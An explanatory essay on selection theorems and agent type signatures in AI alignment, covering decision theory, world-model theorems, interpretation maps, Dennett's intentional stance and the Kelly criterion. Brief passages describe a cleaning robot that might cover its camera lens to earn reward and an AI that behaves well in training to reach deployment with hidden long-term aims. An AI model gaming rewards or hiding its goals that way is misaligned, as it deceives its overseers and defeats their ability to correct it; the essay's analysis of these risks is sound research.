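# Agent Type Signatures and Selection Theorems

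## Agents, selection processes and type signatures

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the kind of system that a selection process tends to produce. The process may be natural selection, neural network training or market competition, and the system may be a bacterium, a game-playing program or a trading firm. Here, an agent is any system whose actions seem directed at some goal. A selection theorem's conclusion is part of an agent type signature, which describes an agent's components, what passes between them and the world, and how they map onto the cells or circuits that implement them.

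The subject developed within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. John Wentworth named it and set out a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021), though several of the results he included were much older. The coherence theorems show that an agent that avoids certain kinds of needless loss behaves as if it were maximising a numerical score. The good regulator theorem concerns when a controller must contain a model of what it controls, and the Kelly criterion is a rule for how much of one's money to bet. In Wentworth's view, these results suggest similar conclusions but have gaps, and their assumptions fit real agents badly.

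### Types in programming

The phrase "type signature" comes from programming. A type is a set of values together with the operations that apply to them, as Cunningham explains in *Exploring Languages with Interpreters and Functional Programming* (2022), and a function that takes a value of type t1 and returns one of type t2 has the type t1 → t2. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an explainer for newcomers, gives the examples "add 1" and "multiply by 2", which both have the type number → number. The two functions agree only at the input 1, because the type specifies the kind of input and output but not which output each input gives.

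In many programming languages, functions are values, so one function can take another as input. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth favours a type of this nested form, (A → B) → A, as a starting point for agents.

Some types constrain a function much more than number → number does. In 1989 the computer scientist Philip Wadler showed that the type of a polymorphic function, one that works on values of any type, is enough by itself to derive a theorem about the function. *Theorems for free for the unenlightened* gives the example of a function that takes a list of any type and returns a list of the same type. If it returns "shoe" when given the letters of "schooled", it must return "SHOE" when given "SCHOOLED". Because the function has to work on every type of list, it cannot use any property of letters and can only drop, copy or rearrange the elements. A type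 signature for agents would be useful to the extent that it ruled things out in this way.

### A cleaning robot as a decision problem

Most theorems about agents use vocabulary from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. A robot that mops one room can illustrate the terms. The floor has two *states*, dirty and clean. At each step the robot has two *actions*, mop and wait. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose that mopping a dirty floor cleans it with probability 0.8, and that a dirty floor stays dirty if the robot waits. A clean floor stays clean with probability 0.9 if the robot waits, and with probability 1 if it mops.

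A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose this robot earns 1 point for every step that ends with a clean floor and loses 0.2 points each time it mops, to account for battery use. When chance affects the outcome, the quantity to compare is expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Put together, these pieces make a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) specifies one by six items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so it makes no difference how the floor came to be dirty. Reinforcement learning usually splits utility into a reward r for each step and adds the rewards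 up, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) sets out:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The mopping robot will run for only two steps, so γ can be 1.

A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. If the floor starts dirty, the best policy is to mop a dirty floor and leave a clean one alone. The first mopping is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in expectation. On the second step the robot either finds a clean floor and waits, worth 0.9, or finds a dirty one and mops again, worth 0.6. The total is

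0.6 + (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 1.44.

A robot that always mops gets 0.8 instead of 0.9 when the floor is already clean, which lowers its total to 1.36. Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible performance on the same task, is 0.08. A robot that never mops scores 0 and has a regret of 1.44. A crude test would reject the idle robot and might well keep the other two. For a system that is still learning, researchers add up the regret over repeated attempts, as in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014). A good learner's total regret grows slowly.

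All of this gives the robot direct access to the state of the floor. A real robot has a camera, and cameras err. Under *partial observability* the world still runs as an MDP, but the agent receives only an observation that carries incomplete information about the state. Say the camera reads "dirty" on 90% of dirty floors and on 20% of clean ones. After one mopping the floor is still dirty with probability 0.2. If the camera now reads "dirty", Bayes' rule raises that probability to

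(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53.

This is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account, and the earlier 0.2 is the prior. With a posterior of 0.53, mopping again is worth about 0.69 and waiting about 0.42, so the robot should mop. The same camera reading at the start, when the floor was certainly dirty, would have left the probability at 1. How a reading changes the probability depends on what came before it, so for partially observable problems, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines policies that take all past observations and actions as input.

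Whoever models a system as an MDP chooses how detailed the description is. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows actions as small as the voltage on a robot arm's motor and as large as the decision to go to graduate school. Two people could also describe the same robot with quite different states.

### Wentworth's three questions

A policy already has a type. For the robot with perfect sight it is state → action, and with a camera it is history → action. But this is about as informative as number → number. A printed table with one action for every possible history has that type, and so does a machine that works out the consequences of each action before it moves. Wentworth wanted a description that reaches inside, and he broke it into three questions:

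- Representation: what are the agent's high-level components, and what data structures can represent them?
- Interfaces: what are the inputs and outputs of those components, among themselves and with the environment?
- Embedding: how does that abstract description relate to the low-level system that implements the agent?

His worked example is the coherence theorems, where the representation is a utility function and a probability distribution. The interfaces are bets. The agent's actions are choices among them, and it updates the distribution on its observations by Bayes' rule. The embedding is minimal, since the theorems state only that the agent behaves as an expected utility maximiser would, whatever its internal structure.

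Wentworth listed more specific questions under the three main ones. Does the agent have a world model, and if so, which physical things do its variables represent, and what is the model physically made of? Does it have a goal, and what does the goal take as input? Does it search for good actions within its model, or by trying things in the world? Does agent-like behaviour imply an agent-like architecture? He thought the question about the inputs to goals was especially neglected. Coherence theorems define utility over the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often define it over states of the world or sequences of states. Human goals seem to concern things like a friend's happiness, which nobody observes directly and which appear only as variables in a person's world model.

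*Understanding Selection Theorems* uses three imaginary mopping robots to show how an agent's type signature can matter in practice. Robot A prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers an unpolished one, so it applies and strips polish forever. It also treats its current camera image as the state of the world, so if someone holds a photograph of another room up to the lens, it acts as if it were in that room. Robot B has neither fault. Robot C outputs sentences instead of motor commands, so it stands beside the mop repeating "pick up mop". Which type signature works also depends on the environment. A program that plays Pac-Man can safely treat the screen as the state of the world, because the screen shows everything it needs.

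The explainer attributes A's trouble with the polish to a goal that takes the room's current state as input. A reader objected that B's goal probably does the same. According to this correction, B's goal assigns each room a number, which B then acts to raise. A's goal may instead turn a room directly into an action or a preferred next room, and nothing stops such a goal from leading A in circles. The correction seems right. Another reply raised a harder problem, that talking about a "goal component" already assumes the agent has one.

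Embedding is the least familiar of the three questions, and Wentworth came to it through biology. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell attaches phosphate groups to a sensor molecule on its surface when sugar is present, and a slower mechanism returns their number to a baseline if the concentration stays constant. The phosphate count therefore tracks whether sugar is rising or falling. The cell keeps swimming while sugar rises, and when sugar falls it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this in terms of goals and internal models, but the models they write down are of chemical dynamics, and they have no general method for deriving the goal from the chemistry.

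### Selection processes and what they select

A selection process keeps some systems and discards or alters others according to performance. In natural selection, organisms vary and the variants that leave more offspring become common. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, alters a single system again and again. A network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a loss L(θ) measures how badly it does on the training data. The procedure computes the direction in which a small change to θ would reduce the loss fastest, takes a small step of size η in that direction, and repeats:

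θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Markets select more indirectly. Traders who bet badly lose money and therefore influence over prices, and the worst go bankrupt. An engineer who scraps some prototypes and keeps others is also running a selection process.

These processes differ in ways that could matter to a theorem. In a comment on Wentworth's follow-up post, Edouard Harris observed that training a neural network is selection without competition. He suggested that when individuals do compete, most of the complexity each one faces soon comes from its rivals, even if the environment started out simple.

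A selection process and the system it selects can both be optimisers, which alignment researchers call outer and inner optimisers. Evolution is an outer optimiser and a person planning a career is an inner one, and their aims need not match. Natural selection favoured whatever led to descendants, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that people vary in how much they want status, novelty or children. Culture has also shaped much of what people want. The same mismatch can occur in the mopping robot. Suppose training rewards it whenever the camera reads "clean". This may produce a robot that acts to clean floors, or one that acts to obtain clean readings and will cover the lens if it can. If the robot never has a chance to cover the lens during training, both versions earn identical rewards.

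The outer and inner processes also work at different times. Training has to settle on choices that do well across all the houses the robot might enter, while the finished system can use what it observes in the house it is in. Wentworth makes this point in more general terms.

### What the programme was for

Wentworth expected selection theorems to help most with human values. One ambitious approach to alignment is to build an AI that learns what people value and then acts on it. But behaviour alone does not reveal values. If the owner of the mopping robot leaves a spill overnight, she may not mind it, or she may mind it but be tired. To tell which, the robot needs an assumption about how her wants produce her actions. The standard assumption is that people maximise a utility function, which Wentworth thinks is wrong. Natural selection produced humans, so a theorem about what it produces might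 supply a better assumption. In *The Plan*, his overview of his research priorities, Wentworth phrases the question as "What's the type signature of human values?"

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the original post, doubted that selection theorems would reveal the right form for human values. He expected researchers to choose one by asking directly what they need from it, such as the ability to compare two models' ratings of the same possible future. Wentworth replied that the system under study may not fit the form they choose. A single best estimate with an error bar is a convenient summary of a prediction, but it is badly misleading if the prediction has two separate peaks. This reply seems fair, but it shows only that a convenient form can fail, not that a selection theorem will find the right one.

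The other main use was to predict what kind of system training produces, including systems nobody meant to build. Wentworth hoped for theorems that would identify the selection pressures under which inner agents arise and help researchers decide what to look for inside a trained network. Such theorems would be valuable because good behaviour during training does not reveal which internal structure produced it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens whichever internal patterns led to reward, and finds several very different motivations that would all do well under it. An AI might pursue reward for its own sake, have an unrelated long-term aim and behave well to reach deployment with its influence intact, or have several narrower drives that happen to fit the training tasks. These AIs could act alike throughout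 training and diverge afterwards.

*How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* proposes extending this second use. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have to redo much of their work whenever a new architecture appears. With a suitable theorem, they could take a structure in one network, infer which feature of the environment had selected for it, and look for the corresponding structure in another network. According to the post, the theorems needed for this did not yet exist.

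DragonGod, a reviewer on LessWrong, called the selection theorems programme the most promising line of work in agent foundations, the study of agency in general, but doubted that "agent" was the right category. A base language model, trained only to predict text, is powerful but not much like an agent, so theorems restricted to agents might not cover it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the work worth doing but was more excited about studying particular paths by which people might build advanced AI. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* is closer to what he had in mind. It offers a theory, without a theorem, of why current training tends to produce human-like assistants, starting from the fact that predicting text well involves generating realistic human dialogue.

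In *The Plan*, Wentworth put a theory of abstraction first, which would explain how a few high-level quantities can stand in for many physical details. He expected selection theorems to then accomplish most of what remained. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still centres on abstraction and describes the search for the next step as "wide open".

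## What it means for a system to have a type signature

Someone who says that a robot has a world model may mean only that it behaves as if it had one, or that an engineer could open the robot and find the model inside. Selection theorems reach conclusions at both of these extremes and at two points in between. A reader who mistakes a weaker kind of conclusion for a stronger one will think a theorem proves much more than it does.

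### Four strengths of claim

In the definitions below, h is the agent's history of observations and actions, and g is the goal it was given, if any. The policy π(a | h, g) gives the probability of each action a.

- A *behavioural claim* is that the system acts as if it had the structure. For a world model and a goal, this means that some model and some utility function exist for which π is the best policy, or comes within a stated distance of the best.
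- An *informational claim* is that someone could compute the structure from the policy. A single fixed procedure must work for every agent and environment in the class. Otherwise the procedure could ignore the policy and print an answer that its author had written in beforehand.
- A *memory claim* is that the system's internal state must keep certain histories apart. If M(h) is whatever the system retains of h, then π(a | h, g) = π(a | M(h), g), and the claim specifies pairs of histories for which M(h) ≠ M(h′).
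- An *architectural claim* is that the system contains distinct parts that play the roles the structure names. Altering the part that serves as the world model should change the system's behaviour as a change of belief would.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the informational claim that the policy of a sufficiently competent agent "fully determines" an approximate model of its environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses the formula for memory given above and proves that if two histories call for confident and opposite predictions, an agent that treats them alike must do badly on at least one.

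None of these claims implies the next. For example, the mopping robot with perfect sight mops a dirty floor and leaves a clean one alone. This policy is exactly optimal, so the behavioural claim holds. But the same policy would be optimal if mopping succeeded with any probability above 0.2, so even someone who knew the robot's rewards could not infer from its behaviour that the true probability is 0.8.

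We can also recover a model from the policy of an agent that has no memory. For example, suppose that for each number k, a machine bets on whether 100 tosses of a biased coin will give more than k heads, and it always picks the likelier answer. If it bets yes for every k up to 69 and no from 70 onwards, the coin must land heads about 70% of the time. The machine needs no memory, because each answer depends only on the current bet. Richens and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this method to recover transition probabilities.

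A machine can distinguish every history without containing a model. It could record everything it observes and use that record to look up an action in an enormous table.

The implications can also fail in the other direction. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might learn a world model but make errors in planning, so its policy may not reflect what it has learned.

### Five hard cases

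The table below applies the four claims to five systems. The structure in question is a world model together with a goal.

| System | Behavioural | Informational | Memory | Architectural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Trivially | No | No | No |
| Uniformly random policy | Trivially | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | One bit, in some designs | A goal but no model |
| *E. coli* near sugar | Yes | Barely | Yes | A part that tracks the trend; the rest is unclear |
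| Look-up table copying a planner | Yes | Yes, if the planner's policy reveals a model | Yes | No |

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) discusses a doorstop. An observer can consistently interpret it as believing that the door is in a position from which it will stay open, and as wanting the door to be open. But a doorstop has only one state, so this belief stays the same whatever happens to the door. Its policy is to do nothing, and would be the same in any environment, so an observer can't learn anything about the doorstop's environment from it.

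A uniformly random policy gives every action the same probability regardless of what has happened. If a utility function rates all outcomes equally, every policy is optimal for it, including the random one. Richens and colleagues use this case to distinguish their result from older theorems that fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's choices. It may be possible to fit both to random behaviour, but an agent can act at random without learning a world model.

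People have disagreed for decades about whether thermostats are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) cites AI researchers who count them as agents and philosophers who insist that they only behave like agents in some ways. The question is easier to answer when split into four. Suppose that a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 24 °C. At 22 °C it heats if the room has been warming up from 20 °C and stays off if the room has been cooling from 24 °C, so it has to store one bit about the past. A thermostat with a single switching temperature does not need that bit. The dial acts as a goal, since turning it changes the temperature that the thermostat maintains. But no part of the device predicts how the room will respond to heating, and its policy would be the same in a draughty room as in a sealed one.

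*E. coli* needs memory for a similar reason. Two cells can be in the same concentration of sugar, one having come from a weaker solution and the other from a stronger one. The first tends to keep swimming and the second to tumble, so something inside them must differ. Each cell keeps a chemical record of recent sugar levels on its sensor molecules, so an architectural claim holds for this one component. It is much less clear whether the cell also has a part that could be called a goal or a planner. We can infer little about the cell's surroundings from its policy, except that a rising trend in sugar is worth following.

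The look-up table is the hardest of the five. It has one row for every history, listing the action a planner would take. For the mopping robot with a camera, which has two possible readings per step, a table covering 20 steps has about two million rows, and one covering 100 steps has about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Because the table behaves exactly as the planner does, and the procedure of Richens and colleagues takes only the policy as input, the procedure recovers the same model from both. Finding the right row also requires distinguishing any two histories that call for different actions.

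The table still contains no world model in the architectural sense. If the owner lays a new floor on which mopping works less well, an engineer can correct one number in the planner's model, and every move that depends on it will change. In the table, the engineer would have to rewrite each affected row separately. A limit on size might rule such tables out, but showing that requires a further argument.

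Interpretability researchers run a similar test on trained networks by altering an internal feature and checking whether behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because an agent that adapts well to such alterations must already have a causal model of the world. Circularity seems less of a risk when researchers observe the adaptation than when they assume it.

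### Trivial attribution

If a rock and a random policy can pass the behavioural test, the test demands very little. McGregor and colleagues describe a framework in which an observer attributes to a system both an imagined environment and a notion of success within it. The system counts as rational if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. They prove that for any deterministic policy, some combination of environment and success makes that policy the only optimal one. The proof builds an environment in which any departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. An observer can therefore always explain what a system does by attributing to it the belief that it must do exactly that to succeed.

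They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour. Randomness makes only a small difference. A randomised policy can be optimal but never uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do equally well.

Wentworth ran into the same problem with *E. coli*. In the comments on his post about the theorems he hoped for, he wrote that some choices of world model and utility function would make the description of the cell "tautological/trivial". He wanted to know the sense in which *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximiser "and a rock doesn't". In the AXRP interview, he described ideal agency as a limiting case and said he expected humans to be closer to it than *E. coli*, and both to be much closer than a rock.

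An attribution has content only if some behaviour would refute it. An observer who chooses the utility function after watching the system can always find one that fits. If a rock sits on a ledge, the observer can say that it wants to stay there, and if it falls, that it wanted to be lower. The claim that *E. coli* seeks sugar can be refuted because it specifies the goal in advance. If it is true, the cells should gather around a sugar cube wherever someone drops it in the dish, and cells that scattered would count against it.

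Wentworth thought coherence theorems could supply non-trivial attributions of this sort. He compared them to stock options, whose prices imply a probability for each possible future price of the stock. The trade-offs an agent accepts could similarly reveal its probabilities and utilities. Critics reply that these theorems face their own triviality objection.

The newer theorems about world models and memory avoid triviality by fixing the tasks beforehand and comparing the agent with the true environment. A poor choice of tasks can still make the result trivial. If one answer is almost always correct, a policy that always gives that answer will have very low regret, but this won't show what the agent can tell apart. Nayebi therefore assumes that each of the two possible bets is clearly correct in some minimum share of cases.

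### Interpretation maps

Someone who can look inside a system has evidence beyond its behaviour. One precise answer to Wentworth's question about embedding is a map from physical states to beliefs and actions. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced such an *interpretation map* for systems that receive inputs but do not act. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extended it to systems that also pursue a goal. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, like the problem facing the mopping robot with a camera.

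The physical system has a state m. It outputs an action ω(m), receives an input i and moves to a new state m′. The observer then supplies three things:

- a set of hidden states x that the outside world might be in, with a reward for each action in each state;
- a model κ(x′, i | x, a), the probability that action a in hidden state x leads to hidden state x′ and input i;
- the interpretation map ψ(x | m), the probability that the system, when in physical state m, supposedly gives to hidden state x.

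These choices must fit the way the system actually changes. Whenever m′ can follow m on input i, and the attributed beliefs gave that input some chance of occurring, Biehl and Virgo's consistency condition requires

ψ(x′ | m′) = [Σₓ κ(x′, i | x, ω(m)) ψ(x | m)] / [Σₓ″ Σₓ κ(x″, i | x, ω(m)) ψ(x | m)].

The top line is the probability of reaching x′ and receiving i, and the bottom line is the total probability of receiving i. The right-hand side is therefore the Bayesian posterior, and the condition is that the belief attached to the new physical state must equal it. A second condition covers actions. If π* is the optimal policy for the POMDP, then

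ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The system must do what would be best given the beliefs that the map attributes to it.

The mopping robot shows how this constrains an interpretation. Suppose an observer labels one state of its chip "the floor is certainly dirty". After the robot mops, the chip must move to a state labelled with a 0.53 probability of dirt if the camera reads "dirty", and to one labelled 0.03 if it reads "clean". With one step left, the robot must mop in the 0.53 state and wait in the 0.03 state. The labels are wrong if the chip moves to the same state after either reading.

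To show that non-trivial examples exist, Biehl and Virgo took a POMDP with two hidden states that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. They built a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first hidden state. The machine takes one action when this number is below 0.1188 and the other when it is 0.1188 or above.

The conditions concern only the system's own workings, so the beliefs can be consistent but wrong. A robot moved to another house may keep updating its beliefs correctly under a false model. A system can also have several consistent interpretations. Virgo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a machine that counts two kinds of input, say heads and tails. An observer can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, which could have any value, or as working out which of two particular biases the coin has.

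Virgo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version in which a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. The thermostat that switches at 20 °C and 24 °C has a non-trivial interpretation of this kind. Suppose the room warms by at most a degree per step while the heating is on and cools by at most a degree per step while it is off. An observer can then attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is between 19 °C and 24 °C when the heating is on, and between 20 °C and 25 °C when it is off. Unlike the doorstop's belief, this one changes with the thermostat's state.

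Every system has a trivial interpretation, but the 2021 paper shows that some systems have no other. Consider a system with finitely many states in which any state can follow any other, whatever the input. For a given starting state and input, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief. Since any state might come next, every state must be assigned that same belief. So it is false that such a system's beliefs change, and the behavioural test never refuted a claim this clearly.

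However, the exact condition may be too strict for biology. Because of chemical noise, almost any small change in a cell's record of recent sugar levels has some chance of happening, so *E. coli* might turn out to have only trivial beliefs. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition excludes approximate Bayesian updating.

It also does not distinguish the planner from the look-up table. An observer can label each row of the table with the posterior given that row's history. These labels update by Bayes' rule, and the actions are optimal if the planner's were. An interpretation map constrains how internal states change, so it can establish more than a behavioural claim, but it does not establish an architectural one.

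### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already argued that attributing beliefs is partly a matter of interpretation. His *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views. According to realism, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that an observer can often guess reliably. According to interpretationism, it is more like having style or talent.

Dennett's own approach starts from prediction. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system from the physical laws that govern its parts. One who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the parts, attributes beliefs and desires to the system, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them. In Biehl and Virgo's summary, a system counts as an agent if the intentional stance gives better predictions than the physical stance. A rock fails this test because attributing beliefs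 and desires to it does not improve the predictions.

Dennett thought that observers find real patterns in human affairs rather than simply inventing them, and that these patterns persist through a great deal of physical variation. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which he compares an Earthling, who predicts people from their beliefs and desires, with a Martian, who charts their physical movements. The Earthling succeeds because of these patterns, but that success would look miraculous to anyone without the intentional stance.

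Biehl and Virgo ask instead whether the beliefs and goals in a proposed interpretation are consistent with the system's known physical dynamics. This question has a definite answer, but an observer must know the dynamics to find it, and a consistent interpretation may be useless for prediction. McGregor and colleagues call this last problem a crucial gap in their own framework, which determines which attributions are permissible but not which are good. They suspect that considering limits on what a system can compute or remember could close the gap.

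Dennett's test has difficulties too. The look-up table passes it, since nobody could read through 10³⁰ rows but anyone could predict the table's output by asking what a planner would do. Dennett was also willing to take the intentional stance towards the thermostat, but *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, so only the description in terms of wanting food unites them. In a thermostat, one mechanism already explains every case. By this standard *E. coli* is probably closer to the thermostat than to the animal, at least in its response to sugar, because a single signalling mechanism accounts for most of what it does.

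## The three parts of a selection theorem

A selection theorem has to specify what the world is like, what decides whether a system is kept, and what the successful systems have in common. The general form is:

*For every environment in class E, any system that scores well under selection pressure P has structure S.*

The class E covers tasks as well as surroundings. Nayebi's theorem about world models, for instance, assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes a particular family of prediction tasks. The choice of tasks limits what the theorem can prove because, as Nayebi points out, an agent doesn't have to draw distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a robot that mops windowless rooms doesn't need to know whether it is raining.

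P can be a mechanism, such as gradient descent, or a criterion, such as never accepting bets that are certain to lose money overall. The older theorems mostly use criteria, which are easier to work with because a mathematician can start from a structure and look for a condition that only systems with that structure meet. But the condition may already assume the conclusion, and a criterion also needs a separate argument that some real process enforces it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies gradient descent as the most salient pressure on today's most powerful systems, and suggests that others could become more relevant, such as users replacing models that perform badly.

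Changing P alone can reverse the result. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) started two markets with similar populations of language-model agents. In the market that selected on accuracy, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that selected on tokens (the units of text a model processes), accuracy fell from 37% to 10% and mean token use dropped from 309 to 160. A neutral condition produced no significant change.

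S can be any of the four kinds of claim, from behavioural to architectural, but it is rarely a whole type signature. Wentworth observes that a theorem usually assumes some parts of the signature and derives others. The coherence theorems, for example, assume that the agent interacts with the world only through bets.

### The order of the quantifiers

The template has two readings:

1. If a system scores well in even one environment in E, it has S.
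2. If a system scores well in every environment in E, it has S.

Suppose S is "treats clean and dirty floors differently", and scoring well means being exactly optimal. Let E contain the ordinary room from earlier and a room where a dog dirties the floor again before every step. A robot that always mops is optimal in the dog's room, so reading 1 is false. The same robot falls short of optimal by 0.08 in the ordinary room. A robot optimal in both rooms has to leave a clean floor alone, so reading 2 is true.

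Adding environments to E makes reading 1 harder to prove, because each new environment might contain a counterexample. It makes reading 2 easier to prove but harder to apply to a real system, because the system must pass more tests.

The same issue arises with goals. Richens and colleagues assume a bound on the agent's regret for every goal in a family, whereas Nayebi assumes a bound only on the average regret. Nayebi's weaker assumption covers more agents, including some that fail badly on a few goals, but the result bounds only the average error in the recovered model, so any single transition probability could be far off.

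A selection theorem must show that every system that scores well has S, not just that some system with S scores well. Decision theorists have known for decades that an agent facing partial observability can act optimally by tracking a Bayesian posterior, so beliefs are sufficient. Nayebi set out to show when something like beliefs is necessary.

### The Kelly criterion

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while the bookmakers are still taking bets. The wire is noisy, so some of the tips are wrong. Suppose that each tip is right with probability 0.6 and that bets pay even money. The gambler stakes a fraction f of his current wealth each time, so a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After N bets, of which he wins W, his wealth is

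V_N = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^(N − W).

Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives his average growth per bet:

(1/N) ln(V_N / V₀) = (W/N) ln(1 + f) + (1 − W/N) ln(1 − f).

By the law of large numbers, W/N approaches 0.6 with probability 1. His long-run growth rate is therefore

G(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero when f = 0.2. For a win probability p above one half, the best fraction is 2p − 1. Staking 20% gives G ≈ 0.020 per bet, and staking 50% gives G ≈ −0.034. A gambler can lose money on a favourable coin because losses multiply too. Three wins and two losses at a 50% stake multiply his wealth by 1.5³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.84, while at a 20% stake they multiply it by 1.2³ × 0.8² ≈ 1.11. For this coin, any constant stake above about 39% eventually drives his wealth towards zero.

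But the average outcome keeps improving as the stake rises. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) calculated what a player who starts with $25 and stakes 20% can expect after 300 flips of a 60% coin. The table adds the same calculation for three other stakes.

| Stake | Mean wealth after 300 bets | Median wealth after 300 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about $9,500 | about $2,300 |
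| 20% | about $3.2 million | about $10,500 |
| 50% | about $65 trillion | less than a tenth of a cent |
| 100% | about $1.4 × 10²⁵ | nothing |

Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per bet. All of that expected wealth comes from the case where the gambler wins every bet, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷ over 300 bets. A gambler who keeps staking everything goes broke with probability 1.

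Kelly proved that his gambler eventually gets ahead, and stays ahead, of anyone who stakes a different constant fraction, but he left open how the rule compares with strategies that vary the fraction. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, made that comparison for independent repetitions of the same game. He proved that no strategy's wealth can grow without limit relative to the log-optimal strategy's, and that a strategy that does not come close to the log-optimal one in the long run ends up with a vanishing fraction of the log-optimal strategy's wealth. Algoet and Cover later extended the growth result to bets that need not be independent or identically distributed, which enlarges E.

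In the coin game, E is a long series of independent bets at favourable odds, in which the gambler can reinvest his winnings and vary his stakes freely. P is relative wealth after many bets. S is that the gambler acts as if he were maximising the expected logarithm of his wealth, using the true probabilities. This conclusion is informational as well as behavioural. Staking 20% of one's money on heads has the same result as putting 60% on heads and 40% on tails, so anyone who sees a growth-optimal gambler stake a fraction f of his money can calculate the win probability as (1 + f)/2. The conclusion is not architectural, because a machine wired to stake a fifth of its money would do just as well without representing a probability or a logarithm.

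The order of the quantifiers matters here too, because the best stake for a favourable coin differs from coin to coin. If E contained coins whose bias the gambler did not know, he would have to estimate it from past results, and the theorem would then have consequences for memory.

Kelly's mathematics also applies to things other than money. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers a population of copies of one AI agent, called a lineage. In each generation, every copy can either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%, and the rewarded choice is the same for every copy. Copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce, and the rest do not. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the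 first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

### Survival and rationality

None of this shows that anyone ought to maximise the logarithm of their wealth. Kelly used the logarithm because reinvestment multiplies wealth, and taking logarithms turns repeated multiplication into a sum to which the law of large numbers applies. He was explicit that this reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He wrote that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Someone who cares only about expected dollars can stake everything on each bet without making a mistake by their own standards, but they will almost certainly go broke and so be missing from any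 later survey of rich gamblers.

The survivors may even be less rational than those they replace. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of market selection, reports that investors who follow a rational rule can lose out to investors whose rule no rational person would adopt. The market selects for growth in wealth, but a rational investor may prefer a safer or more immediate reward to the fastest growth.

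The prediction about survival seems to hold in at least one artificial market. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) set up a betting market among agents built on frontier language models, and in four of five runs the agents' final ranking by wealth matched their ranking by quality of information.

### What counts as scoring well

Kelly's theorem compares growth rates over an unlimited number of bets. Other selection theorems define success differently, and the definition affects which systems a theorem covers.

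The most demanding condition is *exact optimality*, meaning that no system does better. It makes proofs easier, but few real systems meet it. A weaker condition is that the system is *not dominated*, meaning that no alternative does at least as well everywhere in E and better somewhere. This condition can be very weak. Suppose the mopping robot might be in the ordinary room or in one where the stains never come out, and it cannot tell which without mopping. A robot that never mops scores 0 out of a possible 1.44 in the ordinary room, but it is still undominated, because any robot that tries mopping wastes battery in the room with permanent stains.

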